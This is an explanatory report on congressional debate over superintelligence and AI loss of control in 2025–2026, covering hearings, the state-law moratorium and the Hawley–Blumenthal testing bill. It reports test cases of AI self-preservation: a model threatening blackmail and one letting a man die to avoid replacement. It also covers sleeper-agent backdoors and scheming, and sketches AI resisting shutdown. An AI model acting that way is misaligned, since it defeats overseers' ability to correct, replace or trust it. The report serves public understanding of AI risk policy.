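# Superintelligence and loss of control in the United States Congress, 2025–2026

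## What superintelligence and loss of control mean, and what Congress can do about them

In 2025 and 2026, members of the United States Congress began to consider legislation to address the possibility that companies will build AI more capable than any human and that people will then be unable to control it. The subject first came up in scattered remarks at hearings. By December 2026, senators and representatives had proposed bills to test the most advanced models, to let the government shut them down, to require federal approval before release and, in one case, to ban superintelligence permanently. None had become law.

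### The terms

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. It would be better than the best biologists at biology and the best lawyers at law, whereas a chess program that beats every grandmaster is superhuman at only one task. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) places superintelligence a step beyond "artificial general intelligence", the usual name for AI that would equal human reasoning.

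Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, set a lower bar for superintelligence in their bill to ban it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Because matching human performance is enough, this wording would also ban artificial general intelligence. The summary leaves open whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. It also covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, whatever its other abilities.

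A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 and is far from one now. Regulating frontier models therefore requires a test for which ones count. An executive order of June 2026 directs the National Security Agency to judge new models against a secret benchmark, according to heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. Developers who take part can ask whether a model they are working on is likely to qualify.

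An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps with little human direction. Where a chatbot would explain the likely fix for a faulty program, an agent opens the files, changes the code, runs the tests and tries again until they pass, without a person approving each step.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does further research. Suppose a model finds a cheaper way to train models. Its developer uses that method to train a stronger model, which then finds the next improvement sooner.

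Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. In a simple case, operators order an agent to stop, but copies of it are already running on servers they cannot reach. It could also happen slowly, if a government or an industry handed so many decisions to AI systems that nobody could take them back. Neither case requires superintelligence. Experts have not settled on one definition of loss of control. As a result, a politician can apply the term to a minor malfunction, and officials can miss an early warning because they have not agreed what would count as one.

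### Why superintelligence might escape control, and why it might not

The argument that superintelligence would lead to loss of control starts from how companies make AI. Developers train a model by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the finished system may pursue something different from what they intended. A system can achieve almost any aim more easily if it keeps running and has more computers and money, so a capable system with a slightly wrong aim would have reason to resist correction. At present people catch faults by checking a model's work. This gets harder as the model becomes better at the work than they are, and recursive self-improvement could leave them very little time to adapt. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it is "hard to imagine a world where humanity can maintain control" over unconstrained recursive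 self-improvement, as Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). The remark carries some weight because Wang's company is trying to build such systems, but it is his opinion and doesn't prove that control would be lost.

Sceptics dispute several of these steps. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that intelligence is not the same as power, because an AI system can do only what its access to money, machines and networks permits. In their view, people decide on that access, using familiar tools such as audits, permissions and fail-safes. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long held that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate and that engineers need not build one in. Others doubt that progress would be so fast, because experiments need chips and time,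 and a model that thinks faster still has to wait for results. Much of the sceptics' case depends on people keeping the limits in place, and it weakens if firms give their agents ever broader access because their rivals have done so.

Legislators have had one broad scientific assessment to draw on, the second International AI Safety Report. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, published it in February 2026, with an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It treats loss of control as a continuing risk, and heise's *AI Safety Report 2026* highlights its concern that autonomous systems make it difficult for humans to step in and limit damage. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that Bengio called the gap between the pace of AI and the ability to implement safeguards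 a critical challenge. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that the experts recommended no policies, so a senator can cite their findings in support of a testing rule or a ban but can't claim that they endorsed either.

### The President's "Super Intelligence"

In September 2026 President Donald Trump gave "superintelligence" a second meaning when he told the United Nations General Assembly that he would use the word for AI, because "artificial" made it sound fake. He then polled his followers on Truth Social, his social network, and "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). On September 29 he signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires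 federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI".

*'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) calls the new name "an existing term of art", but Trump's order applies it to much more ordinary technology. The order uses the definition of AI already in federal law: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans set. That definition includes spam filters and software that recommends films. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that statutes, existing regulations and old contracts keep the words "artificial intelligence".

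Official statements have become harder to interpret as a result. When Trump said at the United Nations that "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he may have meant that America should lead in AI generally or that it should be first to build machines that surpass people, which are very different policies. The name of the administration's Super Intelligence Task Force suggests superhuman machines, yet the task force has issued guidance on AI compliance for companies. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which technology executives signed on the day of the order, is a separate document of voluntary commitments (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Spelling offers some guidance in written statements, though not in speeches, since the industry usually writes "superintelligence" and the order writes "Super Intelligence."

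The ambiguity could still end up in law. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legal definition of "super intelligence" for Congress, along with possible changes to existing legal references to AI. In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey warned organisations to prepare for two vocabularies that cover the same systems in some settings and different ones in others. Many members of Congress do not want to adopt the new usage. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promised in December that from 2027 Congress would not say "SI" unless it meant a model at or near "the high bar of super intelligence", which is the older sense of the word.

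### How a concern moves through Congress

Asking a question at a hearing is the easiest way for a member of Congress to show concern. Each member gets a few minutes with the witnesses, and nobody has to follow up. A senator who asks a chief executive whether AI could escape human control puts the subject on the record without promising to act. Signing a letter to a company or an agency shows somewhat more commitment, because the signatories endorse a fixed text and usually use it to request something specific. The letter has no legal force, and the recipient can decline to answer.

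Sponsoring a bill takes much more. The member has to settle which systems the law covers, who enforces it and what happens to violators, and opponents can attack every line. A member can announce a bill before formally introducing it, which is when it receives a number. When Sanders and Casar unveiled their ban on September 23, 2026, Roll Call noted that it did not yet have one. After introduction, the House or Senate refers the bill to the relevant committee, a routine step that doesn't indicate support. Most bills go no further, because the committee's chair, who comes from the majority party, decides whether the committee considers them.

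Other members can add their names as cosponsors. For a bill that never reaches a vote, the list of cosponsors is the best public measure of support, though an imperfect one. Some members cosponsor bills they expect to fail, and some who would vote for a bill never cosponsor it. Still, cosponsors endorse a specific text, including its penalties, which goes much further than calling superintelligence dangerous.

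If the committee approves a bill, the majority party's leaders decide whether the full chamber will consider it. The House passes bills by simple majority. In the Senate, most bills first need 60 of the 100 senators to agree to end debate. A recorded floor vote is the best evidence of where members stand, because it includes the positions of members who would have preferred not to take one.

The Senate can also pass a measure immediately by unanimous consent if a senator requests it and no other senator objects. Passage this way shows only that no senator opposed the measure strongly enough to block it. If a senator does object, the views of the other 98 remain unknown. Senators sometimes make requests they expect to fail, because doing so forces an opponent to object in public.

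Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president, who can sign it or veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A bill that has not become law by the end of a two-year Congress expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

Republicans controlled the House and the Senate throughout 2025 and 2026, so Republican chairs and leaders decided which AI bills advanced. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections and take over on January 3, 2027, when every unfinished bill from the previous two years lapses. Democrats will then schedule the hearings and votes, but Trump can still veto the bills they pass. At the United Nations, he repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

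### From concern to prohibition

A member's commitment can be measured by what they have done and by what they want done. On the second measure, positions range from only issuing a warning to supporting a permanent ban.

| Position | What the member supports | What it would mean for a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Voicing concern | No specific rule | No change |
| Requiring evaluation | A legal duty to have models tested for dangerous abilities or behaviour | It must submit its models to testing |
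| Shutdown power | Authority for the government to order a system switched off | It can release a model but may have to withdraw it |
| Licensing | Government approval before release | It must wait for permission |
| Pause | A temporary halt to more advanced AI until a stated condition is met | It must stop work on stronger models for now |
| Prohibition | A permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence | It may never build such a system |

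A single bill can combine several of these. The Sanders and Casar bill would prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules in place. It would then impose licensing by requiring companies to get the department's final approval before releasing a model to the public. Trump's June 2026 order is far less restrictive. It set up a voluntary framework for early government access to new models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence* also covers this point.

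The measures in the lower rows of the table have more drastic aims, but not always larger immediate effects. A pause would stop work at the leading companies on the day it took effect. A prohibition on superintelligence might stop nothing at first if no existing system met the legal definition, or it might cover models already on sale if the definition were loose enough. Two members who say they want to ban superintelligence may therefore be asking for quite different laws.

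## 2025: the first hearings to raise superintelligence, and the fight over state AI laws

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, first testified in the Senate in May 2023. At that hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, read out Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal supposed that Altman had been thinking of the effect on jobs. Two years later, witnesses used similar language before House committees, and some members took it literally.

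Members of Congress at first heard about superintelligence as something America should reach before China. On April 9, 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that the industry thought superintelligence could arrive within a decade. "It is crucial that America get there first," he said. He warned that a Chinese lead would change the balance of power in ways nobody could predict (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Converting Energy into Intelligence*, 2025). His opening statement did not address whether whoever built superintelligence first could control it. The committee had met to discuss electricity for data centres, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, spent most of his statement on tariffs, energy tax credits and privacy.

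Altman returned to the Senate in May, this time before the Commerce Committee, and asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. The AI blogger Zvi complained in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* that Altman talked as if loss of human control were not a risk. The same month Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, testified to a House Judiciary subcommittee, mainly about trade secrets. As background, she said that the leading companies were trying to build AI as capable as human experts, according to CSET's *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*.

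### The hearing of June 25

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which examines competition with China, held a hearing on AI on June 25 on the premise that America had to lead. Fourteen members asked questions during the 100-minute hearing, and four of them asked about AI systems defying or escaping the people in charge of them, according to the committee's official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). Most of the remaining time went to smuggled chips, the Chinese developer DeepSeek, power supply and jobs.

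Mark Beall, one of the three witnesses, had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and now represented the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. He said the United States was in two races with China. One was for commercial and military advantage, "the ancient game of great power politics played with new pieces". The other was for superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time" because eminent scientists were warning that people might lose control of very advanced systems.

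The two races reward speed differently. A country that leads in ordinary AI gets richer and better armed. A country that is first to build a machine it can't control has won nothing, since the machine endangers the builder along with everybody else. Beall did not spell this out to the committee, but he came close in writing. In his prepared statement, Beall (2025) compared the situation to the Cuban missile crisis, wrote that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" and suggested that a treaty might be necessary. He said none of that aloud. What the members heard was a request for a "narrow dialogue" with Beijing if uncontrollable systems appeared imminent, and for a classified federal programme to measure the risks of loss of control and weaponisation. (Federal testing is also at the centre of the bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Blumenthal introduced that September.)

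The weakness in Beall's case is that he warned of two dangers that call for opposite policies: superintelligence "in the wrong hands" and superintelligence that no one controls. The United States has a reason to hurry to beat China if the builder can control the system, but hurrying makes things worse if nobody can. Representative Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, addressed only the first danger. He told the hearing that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century and set the rules for the world, and he wanted the urgency of the Manhattan Project. No one asked him how that country would keep control of the system.

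Thomas Mahnken, who runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, said the least about losing control. He thought America could fail by taking "counsel of our fears" and slowing down, or by letting China steal its inventions. He did worry that Chinese commanders might trust AI too much and convince themselves to start a war they could not win. He also suspected that nobody in China was having a parallel conversation about the risks. He was wrong, at least about scientists. Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, had signed public warnings about loss of control in 2024.

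### What Clark said, and what he held back

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, was the only witness from a company building frontier models. He expected "powerful AI", which he likened to a country of geniuses in a data centre, by late 2026 or early 2027. He then described Anthropic's experiment on Claude Opus 4, its most advanced model at the time. The model worked as an assistant at a fictional firm and could read emails showing that the firm would soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In some runs, it threatened to expose the affair to avoid being replaced. Clark said models from every major developer had done similar things in tests, though only in extreme, artificial settings. He added, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China."

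Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked Clark whether he should worry that his computer could turn on him. Clark said no, because American companies did this research and published it. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese system could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said it could. Anthropic had shown that a developer can plant a "sleeper agent" in a model, a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off, and he estimated that a team would need about a month to test one model for it. "I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn said. In his written evidence, *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) used the sleeper-agent research to argue that testing has limits and that the public therefore needs to be able to trust developers.

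The sharpest criticism of Clark came from people who wanted him to go further. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Zvi granted that Clark said many helpful things but thought he "constantly pulled back from the brink", and accused Anthropic of knowing that matters were worse than it let on. Zvi named no finding that the company was hiding, so the accusation rests on Clark's tone. Clark also made an admission that weighs against it, when Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, described another Anthropic test in which a model could let a man die to avoid being replaced. Krishnamoorthi asked whether the model had chosen to save itself and, in effect, kill the man. Clark first spoke of edge cases, but answered "Correct" when pressed.

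Zvi is more convincing about an exchange near the end. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether some high-risk AI should face mandatory third-party checks, even if the checks only confirmed that a company had kept to its own standards. Clark thought it was too early because experts first had to agree on the tests, which he hoped they could do within a year. By his own forecast, powerful AI might then be only six months away, leaving Congress very little time to make any test compulsory.

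Clark may have had political reasons for caution. If some committee members already suspected him of wanting to slow the industry down, he had an incentive to talk about winning. Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked how Anthropic handled potential conflicts of interest, given that members of its team had held influential roles in the Biden administration and at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work. Clark replied that the company's goal was to "win the race and make technology that can be relied on".

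### What the members made of it

Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, had opened with a clip from *The Matrix* showing what he called a "rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". He said nobody, American or Chinese, should release artificial general intelligence "until we know it is safe", and that he was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require such systems to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to people. Zvi objected that no one knows how to ensure either. Krishnamoorthi called the bill "just common sense" and never used the word "ban", but if Zvi was right, a strict version would have effectively banned release.

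Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, spoke most directly about loss of control. After discussing budget cuts at federal agencies and who should pay for infrastructure, she told Beall that his testimony made clear that superintelligence was one of the largest existential threats "that we face right now". She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, with consequences for everyone, and whether loss of control by any country, "including our own", could create an independent AI actor that the whole world would have to contend with. Her five minutes had run out by then, so she asked for written answers. In *Questions for the Record*, submitted in September, Clark (2025) responded to two other members but not to her.

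Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, observed that a modern AI system "effectively writes the rules" that a programmer would once have written, and that such systems would soon do their own research, sometimes in ways people could not control. Clark said that you wouldn't want a system to design its own successor if it very occasionally tries to blackmail you. Moran also asked what line the Chinese must not cross. Beall replied that the danger starts, for everybody, when a system can build its successors, and that government has to be involved in testing at that point. Moran said he "absolutely" agreed and added that America had to win this race. He had earlier urged Congress to get out of the innovators' way.

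That combination was typical of the morning. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, called for an agreement on the model of the Geneva Conventions to limit what AI might do "at the extremes", but he meant it mainly as a restraint on China and was much less worried about American firms. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said that the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. His questions were about where to put data centres and whether too much safety would cost speed. (Clark compared safety to seat belts, which helped to sell cars, and said that so far he saw no trade-off. Mahnken saw one.)

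The hearing delighted people who had long wanted Congress to discuss such things. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* said the members had shown an awareness "unthinkable just months ago", and the policy researcher Peter Wildeford called it the most serious congressional discussion of AGI in history. That claim is doubtful, since Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, both leading computer scientists, had testified about loss of control to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023. The hearing was new in that members of both parties raised the subject when the topic was something else. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a survey that used one language model to search every member's public statements and another to score them, however, found few members who took AGI seriously and no partisan pattern among those who did. Its method is crude, so the general picture is more reliable than any individual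 score.

### The ten-year moratorium

The members who questioned Clark were also about to decide whether states could regulate his company. On May 22 the House had passed President Trump's tax and spending bill, 215 to 214. One provision barred states and localities from enforcing most laws that regulate AI for ten years. Overriding state laws with federal law is called preemption. This case was unusual because Congress was offering no federal rules to replace the state laws.

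Supporters wanted one national market. Vice President JD Vance had warned in February that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025). The day before the House vote, Republicans at an Energy and Commerce subcommittee hearing attacked Europe's AI Act and stressed the need to stay ahead of China, according to Hendrix (2025), in *Transcript*. The trade body for consumer technology firms later told another subcommittee that state legislators had introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, that these bills often conflicted, and that the small and medium-sized companies that made up four-fifths of its members could not keep up.

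In the Senate, the provision had to fit the rules for budget bills, which need only a simple majority but may contain only measures that affect federal money. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, made compliance with the moratorium a condition of broadband grants. The Senate parliamentarian, who rules on such questions, at first accepted this, but reopened the matter days later, apparently to ensure that states that broke the moratorium would lose only their share of a new $500 million fund and not their share of the existing $42.5 billion. Transformer pointed out that the smaller penalty might tempt California and New York to regulate anyway. Industry groups lobbied hard, and the Meta-funded American Edge Project said it was spending a seven-figure sum on advertisements.

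Members of both parties opposed the provision. Republican senators including Hawley, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Rand Paul of Kentucky reportedly asked their leader to remove it, and Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas, argued against it in the *Washington Post*. The Democratic senator Ed Markey called it "devastating for our country". Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* also reported a letter against it from 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republicans.

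Blackburn decided the outcome on June 30 by abandoning a compromise she had negotiated with Cruz. It would have shortened the pause to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on the use of performers' voices and likenesses, a serious concern for Nashville's musicians. In the early hours of July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to strike the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed. Trump signed the bill without the moratorium on July 4.

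Not all of the 99 senators who voted to remove the provision objected to it. Cruz himself voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed, as did others who would have been content to keep it. The vote is even weaker evidence of fear of superintelligence. Blackburn said she walked away from the compromise because Congress should not stop states from protecting their citizens until it had passed its own laws on children's online safety and privacy. At the June hearing, Moulton had argued that Congress was only now waking up to social media, twenty years after its invention, and would lose the chance to learn from state experiments. His argument rested on uncertainty about where a technology will lead, but his example was harm to girls on existing platforms.

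Among members of Congress, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, came closest to opposing the moratorium because of what AI might become. She had voted for the House bill, then said she had not known it contained the moratorium. "We have no idea what AI will be capable of in the next 10 ..." she wrote in June, and she called it potentially dangerous to tie the states' hands. She also promised not to vote for "the development of Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, but her objection in that same sentence was to "destroying federalism".

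People in the AI industry developed the argument about future abilities more fully. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in the *New York Times* that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years and that a ten-year restriction was far too long. Clark made a similar argument at the June hearing. He wanted a federal framework but, with so little time left, would keep the option of state action open. Beall preferred national safeguards combined with preemption. This evidence suggests that unease about unknown abilities made the ten-year term harder to defend, but that most of the votes came from concerns about child protection and states' rights.

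Preemption returned late in 2025, when Republican leaders tried and failed to attach it to the annual defence bill. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In August 2026, Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) described preemption as a losing issue with voters and one of the hardest parts of any federal AI package to pass.

### The singularity comes up in September

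On September 17 Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, chaired a House Oversight subcommittee hearing on the future of AI. She said Elon Musk had predicted the "singularity" for as early as 2026, and asked one of the witnesses, Samuel Hammond, to define it. Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, described it as the point when AI systems can build their own successors and nobody knows what will come out. He thought 2026 was too early but expected something like it within the decade. Asked for his biggest concern, he said, "That we lose control in some manner." He meant control of either the AI systems themselves or who has them, as dangerous abilities become cheap and spread faster than institutions can adapt.

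Mace took up only the second meaning. She spoke of AI that could hack every electricity grid at once, then of medical records, before her time ran out. The exchange took perhaps two minutes of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's hearing *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025). Members spent far more of the afternoon on jobs, energy and Chinese access to American chips.

Hammond had tried to make them take the subject seriously. He said that every leading American AI company had the explicit goal of building superintelligence and that the companies' leaders were "deadly serious". He asked for government monitoring of frontier models and more research on how to control them, saying the companies were underinvesting in that research. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the Democrats' witness, was "far more skeptical" of AGI and of existential threats. She thought that too little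 was known and that the rush to beat China was already pushing aside protection against fraud, bias and lost jobs.

Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, then read into the record a passage by the British mathematician I. J. Good, who predicted in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would design still better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". In the version Burlison read, the first such machine would be the last invention that man might ever need to make. He stopped before the end of Good's sentence, which adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Burlison asked Hammond for examples of AI improving itself, then compared AI to tractors, which had taken most people off the land and made the remaining farmers far more productive. He expected AI to do the same for other workers. When Turner Lee said she did not think robots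 would be bossing people around yet, he agreed.

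## September 2025: the Hawley–Blumenthal bill to test advanced AI

On September 29, 2025, twelve days after Mace's hearing, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). The bill would require developers of the largest AI models to take part in a federal testing programme and forbid them to release a model if they didn't. In June, Beall had asked a House committee for a classified programme of this kind.

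Hawley and Blumenthal had worked together on AI since 2023, when they published a framework that called for government licences for advanced models. Their 2025 bill, which is less demanding, would require evaluations of advanced models and direct the Energy Department to advise Congress on whether licences should follow.

The senators promoted the bill by citing more familiar concerns than those in its text. In a press release from Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Hawley cited national security, civil liberties and labour protections, and Blumenthal cited infrastructure, labour markets and civil liberties. Neither mentioned superintelligence, but the bill defines it and instructs the department to help Congress determine whether AI systems could reach it, escape human control or "pose existential threats to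 humanity".

### Which models and developers it covers

The bill applies to any AI system whose training took more than 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. Engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it trains on. A model with one trillion parameters crosses the bill's threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Outside estimates put the computing used to train GPT-4 at about a fifth of the threshold, so the bill would not have covered it.

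Joe Biden had used the same figure in his 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked. California's governor signed a transparency law with the same threshold on the day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill. The figure is popular because a developer can measure computing power more easily than a model's abilities. But Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* points out that better methods can produce a stronger model without a larger training run. A small model that learns from a large model's answers can also gain many of the large model's abilities while staying below the threshold.

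The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Biometric Update treats this as a way of keeping the threshold up to date. But a joint resolution must go through the same process as a bill, so the threshold would probably lag behind the technology.

A covered developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. A start-up that heavily retrained someone else's large open model could therefore be covered even if it had never trained a large model itself. The definition also includes people who take "steps to initiate a training run", which is relevant to the dispute over whether the bill covers models still in development.

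### Superintelligence and loss of control in the bill

The bill defines artificial superintelligence as a system that meets all three of its criteria, or could easily be modified to meet them. The system must be able to work autonomously for long stretches in open-ended environments, it must be able to match or exceed human performance across most domains or tasks, and it may be able to change its own functions in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight".

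The bill's definition sets a lower bar for performance than usual, since a system only has to match people, and only on most tasks. The self-modification test narrows the definition, because a machine that beat every living scientist but could not alter itself would not qualify. But that test is loosely worded, and a model that can write and run AI code might arguably meet it already. The loose wording would do little harm in this bill, which does not ban building superintelligence and uses the term only to direct the department's research and advice. A year later, Sanders and Casar used similar wording to define what companies could not build, which makes the looseness matter a great deal.

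The bill gives seven alternative definitions of loss of control, and a system need meet only one. Some describe serious behaviour, such as subverting a shutdown mechanism or altering safety constraints without authorisation. Others would cover trivial faults. One applies if a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", so a chatbot that replies in French after a user asks for English would qualify. Only the last of the seven mentions harm to humanity. The blackmail that Clark described to the House in June would count, since the model pursued a goal its designers had not intended, but so would thousands of ordinary errors. A developer would face no penalty for such a finding, but there is a risk that ordinary errors would obscure the serious cases in the totals the department sends to Congress.

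### What developers hand over and what the department tests

The Energy Secretary would have 90 days from enactment to set up the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The Energy Department runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it already employs people who can test in secret whether a model would help someone build such a weapon.

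Developers would have to provide materials only "on request". The Secretary could ask for a model's code, training data, weights (the parameter values, which are in effect the model itself) and design details, but only if the programme needed them.

The programme's tests would estimate how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Besides loss of control, the term includes scheming, in which a system deceives its designers or operators, for instance by hiding what it can do. It also includes the use of a model as a weapon by foreign adversaries or terrorists, and threats to critical infrastructure. The last kind of incident is "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", which is hard to test for in a laboratory because a team can't measure there, for example, how many jobs a model will eliminate.

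The testers would have to try to break each model's safeguards at least as hard as real attackers are likely to, with teams of comparable skill. The department would also arrange independent assessments where feasible. Each developer would then receive a formal report on the risks found.

The Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment and update it every year. The plan would have to include recommended standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing, and advice on whether a new agency is needed. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the department would also have to develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization". Congress would have to pass another law to adopt any of these proposals.

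The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The ban on releasing models without taking part has no end date of its own, but it would have little effect once the programme ended.

### A model released for 30 days

A company that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold, and sold access to it for 30 days without joining the programme would break two rules. One requires covered developers to participate, and the other bans anyone who has not complied from deploying an advanced system in interstate or foreign commerce. The penalty for breaking either is at least $1 million per day of violation, so the company would owe at least $30 million.

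The company could owe more, because the bill sets a minimum fine but no maximum. A court might also treat the two breaches as separate violations and double the total. If the company was already refusing to participate before the model went on sale, the count would start earlier. The bill names no body to impose the fine and provides no procedure for appeal.

If the company never releases the model and uses it only to help its own engineers, the ban on deployment no longer applies, because the bill defines "deploy" as providing access to a system "outside the custody of the developer". The company must still join the programme. If it refused for the same 30 days, it would face a fine of at least $30 million, unless it persuaded a court that a model it keeps to itself is not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". Once in the programme, it could use the model internally as much as it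 liked.

| What the company does for 30 days | Duty to participate | Ban on deployment | Minimum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells the model without joining the programme | Broken | Broken | $30 million |
| Uses the model only internally without joining | Broken, if the model is for use in commerce | Does not apply | $30 million, if the duty applies |
| Joins, supplies what the department requests, and sells the model despite bad test results | Met | Met | None |

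Biometric Update said the fine was high enough to hurt even the largest companies and to stop them from treating it as a cost of doing business. That is doubtful at the minimum rate of $1 million a day, which comes to $365 million a year, or less than 4% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion annually. A leading developer might pay that to keep a profitable model on sale, although few large companies would want to break federal law openly for a year.

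The bill also sets no delay before the ban takes effect and does not exempt models already on the market, but it gives the department 90 days to create the programme. For up to three months, developers would have to participate in a programme that did not yet exist. Congress could easily fix this by setting a later start date for the ban.

### Whether a model has to pass

Press accounts described the bill in two ways. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that a developer could not deploy a model until it met "required safety criteria". The libertarian magazine Reason, in *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), described "testing and approval before deployment", and Biometric Update wrote of pre-market approvals. By these accounts, a model could fail and the government could keep it off the market. Axios'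 *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* reported only that developers could not deploy until they complied with the programme's requirements, and FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* described the same condition.

Axios and FedScoop described the bill more accurately. A model has to undergo the programme but does not have to pass it. The Senate text sets no safety criteria or passing score, and it gives the Secretary no power to reject a model. The developer only has to participate and supply what the department requests. If the tests showed that a model would readily help to make a biological weapon, the developer would get a report on this finding and could lawfully release the model the next day. The bill does not require a licence, but the department would have to consider licensing, among other things, for the permanent framework.

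The confusion has some basis in the drafting. The bill never defines "participate", so it is unclear whether a developer complies by agreeing to the tests or only when the department has finished them. The bill also gives the department no deadline, and a Secretary who wanted to hold back a model could keep asking for more documents. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan and later joined the Foundation for American Innovation, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", according to Reason. The bill does not grant a legal veto, but it is plausible that officials might use its powers as one.

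Patrick Coyle, who writes a blog on chemical security legislation, made the point more carefully in *Review*. He wrote that the bill gives the department no regulatory authority over developers, but that a compulsory request for information backed by a large penalty makes "a de facto regulatory scheme" (Coyle, 2025). He was certain that it would grow into active regulation. The sponsors plainly expected something similar, since they asked for a plan for permanent oversight within a year.

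### The case for testing first

The sponsors argue that Congress knows too little about advanced AI. Companies decide which dangerous abilities to test for and how much to publish, so legislators must either do nothing or write rules based on the companies' own accounts. Under the bill, the government would gather its own evidence, and Congress would then decide whether to require licences or take stronger measures. A senator could support this without believing that superintelligence is near. Hawley said that testing would leave Congress and the public "better informed about potential risks".

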